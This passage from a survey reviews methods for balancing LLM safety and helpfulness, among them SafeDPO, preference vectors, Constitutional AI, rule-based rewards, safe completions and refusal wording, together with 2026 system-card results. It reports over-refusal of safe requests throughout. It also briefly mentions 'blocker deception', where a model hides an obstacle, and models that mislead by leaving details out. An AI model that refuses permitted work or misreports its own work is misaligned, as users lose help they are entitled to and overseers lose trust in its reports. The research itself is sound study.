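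Menezes and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests through supervised fine-tuning on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions. The model had refused about 1% to 3% of harmful requests before this training, and afterwards it refused 97.2% of 218 new ones. It also refused 9.2% of 184 safe requests. The proportions of training data mattered, since an earlier version with only 11% general data refused half of the safe requests in a smaller test. A model that almost never refuses may need supervised fine-tuning before preference training.

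### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two kinds of label as BFPO but changes the data instead of the target. It keeps a pair if the more helpful answer is safe, swaps the answers if only the less helpful one is safe, and discards the pair if both are harmful. Kim, Kim and colleagues prove that DPO on the resulting data has the same ideal solution as maximizing helpfulness with no harmful answers allowed, a stricter condition than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost.

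The method also adds a margin, Δ, to pairs with one safe and one harmful answer. If $u$ is the usual DPO gap in favour of the safe answer, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(u-\Delta)$. At the start of training $u=0$, so a margin of 2 raises the loss from 0.69 to 2.13 and makes the first updates stronger. In theory the margin does not change the ideal solution.

In practice, the strength of such a term matters. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of losses that includes SafeDPO and tests one on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. At 40 and above, the model became less helpful without becoming safer, which the paper attributes to excessive caution.

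SafeDPO's own results show a similar tradeoff. In a presentation of the work, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety but say it comes "at the cost of conservativeness". Their tests included XSTest, whose safe questions resemble dangerous ones, so SafeDPO appears to comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more safe ones.

### Multi-objective DPO

*Multi-objective DPO*, introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), balances objectives with adjustable weights. A developer first trains a reward model for safety, then runs a version of DPO on the helpfulness comparisons that takes the safety scores into account. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the ideal shift towards the more helpful answer is

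$$\frac{w\,\Delta r_{\text{help}}+(1-w)\,\Delta r_{\text{safe}}}{\tau}$$

where each $\Delta r$ is the more helpful answer's lead in that score. Suppose it leads by 1 point on helpfulness but trails by 3 on safety. With $w=0.8$ the sum is 0.2 and training favours the harmful answer, while with $w=0.7$ the sum is −0.2 and training favours the safe one. This method can therefore let helpfulness outweigh harm, which BFPO with α = 0.5 is designed to prevent.

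Each new weight requires another training run. Zhang and colleagues left the method out of their comparison with BFPO because they considered it too inefficient. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) also combines reward and cost, but uses the combined score to relabel the pairs before training.

### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train separate models and combine them afterwards. They use DPO to make a helpful model and a harmless one, then swap the winners and losers to make an unhelpful model and a harmful one. Subtracting the unhelpful model's weights from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector, and they calculate a harmlessness vector in the same way. The final weights are

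$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}}+\eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

where each $\phi$ is a vector and each $\eta$ sets its strength. A developer can change the balance in seconds, without further training. This makes the tradeoff adjustable but does not remove it.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with BFPO and Safe RLHF on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the refusal rate on TruthfulQA questions, which a model has no safety reason to refuse.

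| Method | Training time | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 19 hours | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 1 hour | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 4 hours | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

BFPO refused the fewest harmless questions but was by far the least harmless of the three. People who ranked the models' answers also placed it last for harmlessness. Its low refusal rate may only mean that it learned little caution. Zhang and colleagues found a large safety gain, but it did not recur with the different base model and training data used here.

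Preference vectors achieved nearly the same harmlessness as Safe RLHF with half as many unnecessary refusals. The method had higher refusal rates on other models, 16.4% on Llama 3.2 3B and 26.3% on Mistral 7B. TruthfulQA is also an easy test of over-refusal, because few of its questions look dangerous. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report results on XSTest.

Liang and colleagues also made an honesty vector from UltraFeedback's honesty scores, which are higher when a model admits what it does not know. Adding it to the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors on Llama 3.2 3B raised the honesty score from −1.17 to 0.35 and lowered harmlessness only slightly, from 3.59 to 3.37. When they added a fourth vector for emotional support, the honesty score fell to −0.07. A reward model produced these scores, so a higher honesty score shows that it rated the answers as more honest,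 not that they contained fewer errors.

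## Constitutional AI, rule-based rewards and safe completions

A separate score or label for harm can penalize harmful answers, but a curt refusal may still get the highest safety rating. Some methods instead reward a model for explaining its objection to a harmful request, refusing without lecturing the user, or helping with the safe part of the request. In their developers' tests, few of which measured honesty, these methods usually made models safer with less loss of helpfulness than human safety labels or ordinary refusal training.

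### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first mixed assistants were often evasive, partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. In December 2022 the company published *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. It starts with a helpful-only model, trained with RLHF on helpfulness comparisons, and a "constitution" of short written principles.

In the first stage, the helpful-only model answers prompts that people or other models wrote to provoke harm. For example, when a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app that it had made up. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. The model critiqued and revised its answer four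 times for each of about 183,000 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, and added the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests to keep it helpful.

The critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without a critique. The helpful-only model could therefore recognize harm when told to look for it. Each round of revision made the answers score higher on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness, so revision alone did not improve the tradeoff between the two.

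The second stage replaces human judgements of harm with AI feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model judges which one better follows a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The judge outputs a probability, so the reward model can learn that one answer is only slightly better. The researchers combined 183,000 of these AI comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on them and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

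Crowdworkers then compared models with 52 billion parameters. After the first stage, the constitutional model was less helpful than both the helpful-only and the mixed model, and its harmlessness was between theirs. After the second stage, it was significantly more harmless than both, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive.

These ratings showed a smaller tradeoff, but the comparison favoured the new method because crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the mixed model had learned from older labels that often rewarded evasion. The researchers did not report a refusal rate on safe prompts. With too much training, the constitutional model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

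The study also included a helpful-only model trained from a base model. Its score on an automatic measure of harmfulness rose as training continued, and the researchers think this is because it became more willing to help with dangerous tasks. Since training began from a base model, the rise probably reflects new compliance more than the loss of safe behaviour.

The principles concerned harmlessness, and the finished assistants were not tested for truthfulness, sycophancy or calibration. The researchers included honesty only in a test of how well models judge answers, and they checked the calibration of the AI labels.

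### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the AI judge to decide what is harmful and what a good refusal looks like. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a more precise method from OpenAI. They break the desired behaviour into statements that a language model can check, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticizes the user's morals". The results adjust the score from a helpful-only reward model:

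$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{help}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is mainly the judged probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight.

For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified rule ranks a non-judgemental refusal highest, a judgemental refusal lower and any compliance lowest. For a safe request, a complete and accurate answer ranks highest and a refusal lowest.

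Suppose the helpful-only reward model gives compliance with a harmful request 2 points, a judgemental refusal 0.5 and a plain refusal 0. Weights of +1 for refusing, −1 for judging the user and −3 for complying change the totals to −1, 0.5 and 1, which puts the answers in the right order. The researchers choose the weights by minimizing

$$\max(0,\;1+R_{\text{worse}}-R_{\text{better}})$$

over pairs of answers, so that the better one leads by at least 1 point. In the example, the plain refusal leads the judgemental one by only 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5. Changing the weight for judging the user to −1.5 brings the loss to zero.

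The researchers used only 518 hand-labelled answers, to refine the instructions for the model that checks the statements. For comparison, they trained another model on safety labels from experienced annotators, who rated four answers to each prompt. The table shows the results for their largest models. The first two columns of results come from human evaluators, and the last two from automatic tests on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and on XSTest.

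| Training | Unsafe answers | Safe requests refused | Unsafe answers, WildChat | Safe requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| With human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Compared with helpfulness training alone, the rules prevented most unsafe answers on WildChat and hardly increased over-refusal. (The automatic tests used some of the same checks as the training, but an independent classifier also found a large drop on WildChat, from 14.3% to 4.8%.)

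The model trained with rules was less safe than the one trained with human labels but refused fewer safe requests, which could simply be a different point on the same tradeoff. A test on smaller models suggests a real improvement. When the rules were weighted more heavily, 1.4% of answers were unsafe, compared with 0.7% with human labels, but the model refused half as many safe requests (12.3% compared with 24.7%).

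Part of the advantage came from weaknesses in the human data. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on this data refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data had a refusal among the low-rated answers, so the reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. They corrected this by adding bad refusals before making the comparison in the table. Safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons, so a small flaw in that data had a large effect.

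OpenAI's helpfulness-only results also differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI's helpful-only reward model did not clearly separate good refusals from compliance with harmful requests, whereas several tests on Anthropic's data found a strong preference for compliance. Helpfulness training also does not always make a model less safe. In the smaller model, reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone raised the share of safe answers from 71.1% to 84.9%, although its training data contained no unsafe requests. The appendix appears to have the headings for safety and over-refusal swapped, so these figures follow the description in the text. Mu and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training encouraged politeness, which may go together with safety.

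Knowledge and reasoning changed little in the researchers' tests, which did not cover truthfulness, sycophancy or calibration. The researchers also note that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

### Safe completions

Training a model to refuse certain requests makes its behaviour depend heavily on how the user words them. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that evaluates the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

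The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a reason and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt is

$$r=h\times s$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal.

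Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0, however helpful the instructions are. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1, and a safe overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6, the highest of the three. But a slightly too detailed answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would get 0.63, more than the overview. The method therefore works only if the safety score falls steeply enough for minor violations.

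Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with safe completions and one with refusal training, and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On ambiguous prompts, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, the safe-completion model was safer and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. On clearly malicious prompts, the two models were similarly safe overall, but the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on requests about illegal activity.

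Among the safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. This gain mostly reflects better refusals rather than more help with the harmful task, since a bare refusal scored 1, safety advice scored 2 and useful alternatives scored 3.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness shrank, because the experiment isolated the training method and the raters did not rely on the policy used in training.

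GPT-5's reasoning model was also 9 percentage points safer than o3 on ambiguous prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. That comparison is less informative about the method because the two models differ in many other ways.

The remaining failures were generally less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because these are shares of unsafe answers only, they would also fall if a model made more minor mistakes. On the wider set of prompts, however, the more serious failures also became rarer as a share of all answers.

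Yuan and colleagues did not test truthfulness, sycophancy or calibration. The reward favours transparent refusals, but they did not measure whether users could tell when a partial answer had left something out. A model could be safe and still mislead users by leaving out important details without saying so.

### Separate training for helping and refusing

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, which Cohere built by training several specialist models and averaging their weights. For the safety specialist, it used preference pairs to teach the model when to help and supervised examples to teach it when to refuse. Both kinds of data counted equally in the loss. Cohere balanced the refusals with factual questions about dangerous topics and harmless requests that look dangerous.

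Cohere chose this split because supervised fine-tuning made models safer more efficiently, while preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. It observed both effects in models with 8 billion and 111 billion parameters. Similarly, Menezes and colleagues taught a small model to refuse using supervised examples after preference training had failed.

| Model | Safe answers to risky prompts | Safe requests refused, XSTest | Safe requests refused, Cohere's test |
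|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ Refresh (earlier model) | 30.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Command A | 70.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Command A was much safer than the earlier model, but the results on over-refusal were mixed. The two models differ in too many ways to show whether the split helped, and Cohere did not publish results for a version without it. The company also says that the final stage of training, which tuned the merged model to human preferences, did most to make responses both safe and helpful.

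Cohere tested one kind of honesty, whether a model recognizes that a set of documents does not contain the answer to a question. Command A was right on 91% of the unanswerable questions and 96% of the answerable ones, compared with 95% and 78% for the earlier model. It was much more willing to answer than the earlier model but slightly worse at recognizing when it could not. These figures are for the finished model, so they don't show how the safety training affected honesty.

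### The wording of refusal examples

Cohere also chose training examples in which the model refused without apologizing, because stock apologies are a common flaw in safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) shows how much such phrases can matter. Kim and Kim divided safe responses to 256 harmful requests into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They then fine-tuned base models on different versions of these responses, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests in two harmful and two harmless test sets.

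| Form of the safe responses | Harmful requests (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | Safe requests (XSTest / OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Varied refusals, then reason | 2% / 2% | 55% / 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% / 4% | 44% / 46% |
| Reason only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| Reason only, naming the harmful act | 4% / 5% | 80% / 72% |

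Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal. The polite opening did nearly as much damage even though it contained no refusal, so much of the problem seems to come from repeating a fixed opening. The model can learn to produce that opening whenever a request contains a risky word, regardless of what the user wants. A reason that names the harmful act gives the model more information about why the request is dangerous.

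Kim and Kim tested this explanation by adding the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with safe questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance hardly changed for safe questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal", though it also fell for those containing "money".

Most of the improvement was a real reduction in the tradeoff, but safety got slightly worse on MaliciousInstruct, where training on reasons alone raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral 7B. Safety against jailbreaks stayed about the same. Kim and Kim did not test honesty, and they used only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training might not have the same effect.

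The ideal refusal under OpenAI's rule-based rewards contains a short apology, the kind of stock phrase that caused trouble here. Over-refusal still stayed low in that study, probably because the rules also directly penalized every unnecessary refusal. Training only on examples of refusals doesn't include that penalty.

### Recent practice

By 2026, many researchers had turned from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes. "Safe Completions" is now a standard heading for safety tests in OpenAI's system cards, including the September card for GPT-6 Astra and the October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals. The tradeoff between safety and helpfulness therefore shrank, but the comparison does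 not show which change in training was responsible.

The cards cover honesty separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a test of "blocker deception", in which a model hides an obstacle that prevented it from doing its work. A model could score well on safe completions and still have this problem.

OpenAI now combines trained refusals with classifiers that monitor use of the system, and it looks for misuse afterwards. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

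These outside safeguards can also increase over-refusal, which OpenAI deliberately accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol in return for more safety. The model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they can interfere with harmless work, and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

External safeguards can also hide weaknesses in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when OpenAI's classifiers were off, while versions with the full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. Developers therefore need to test a model both with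 and without its external safeguards.
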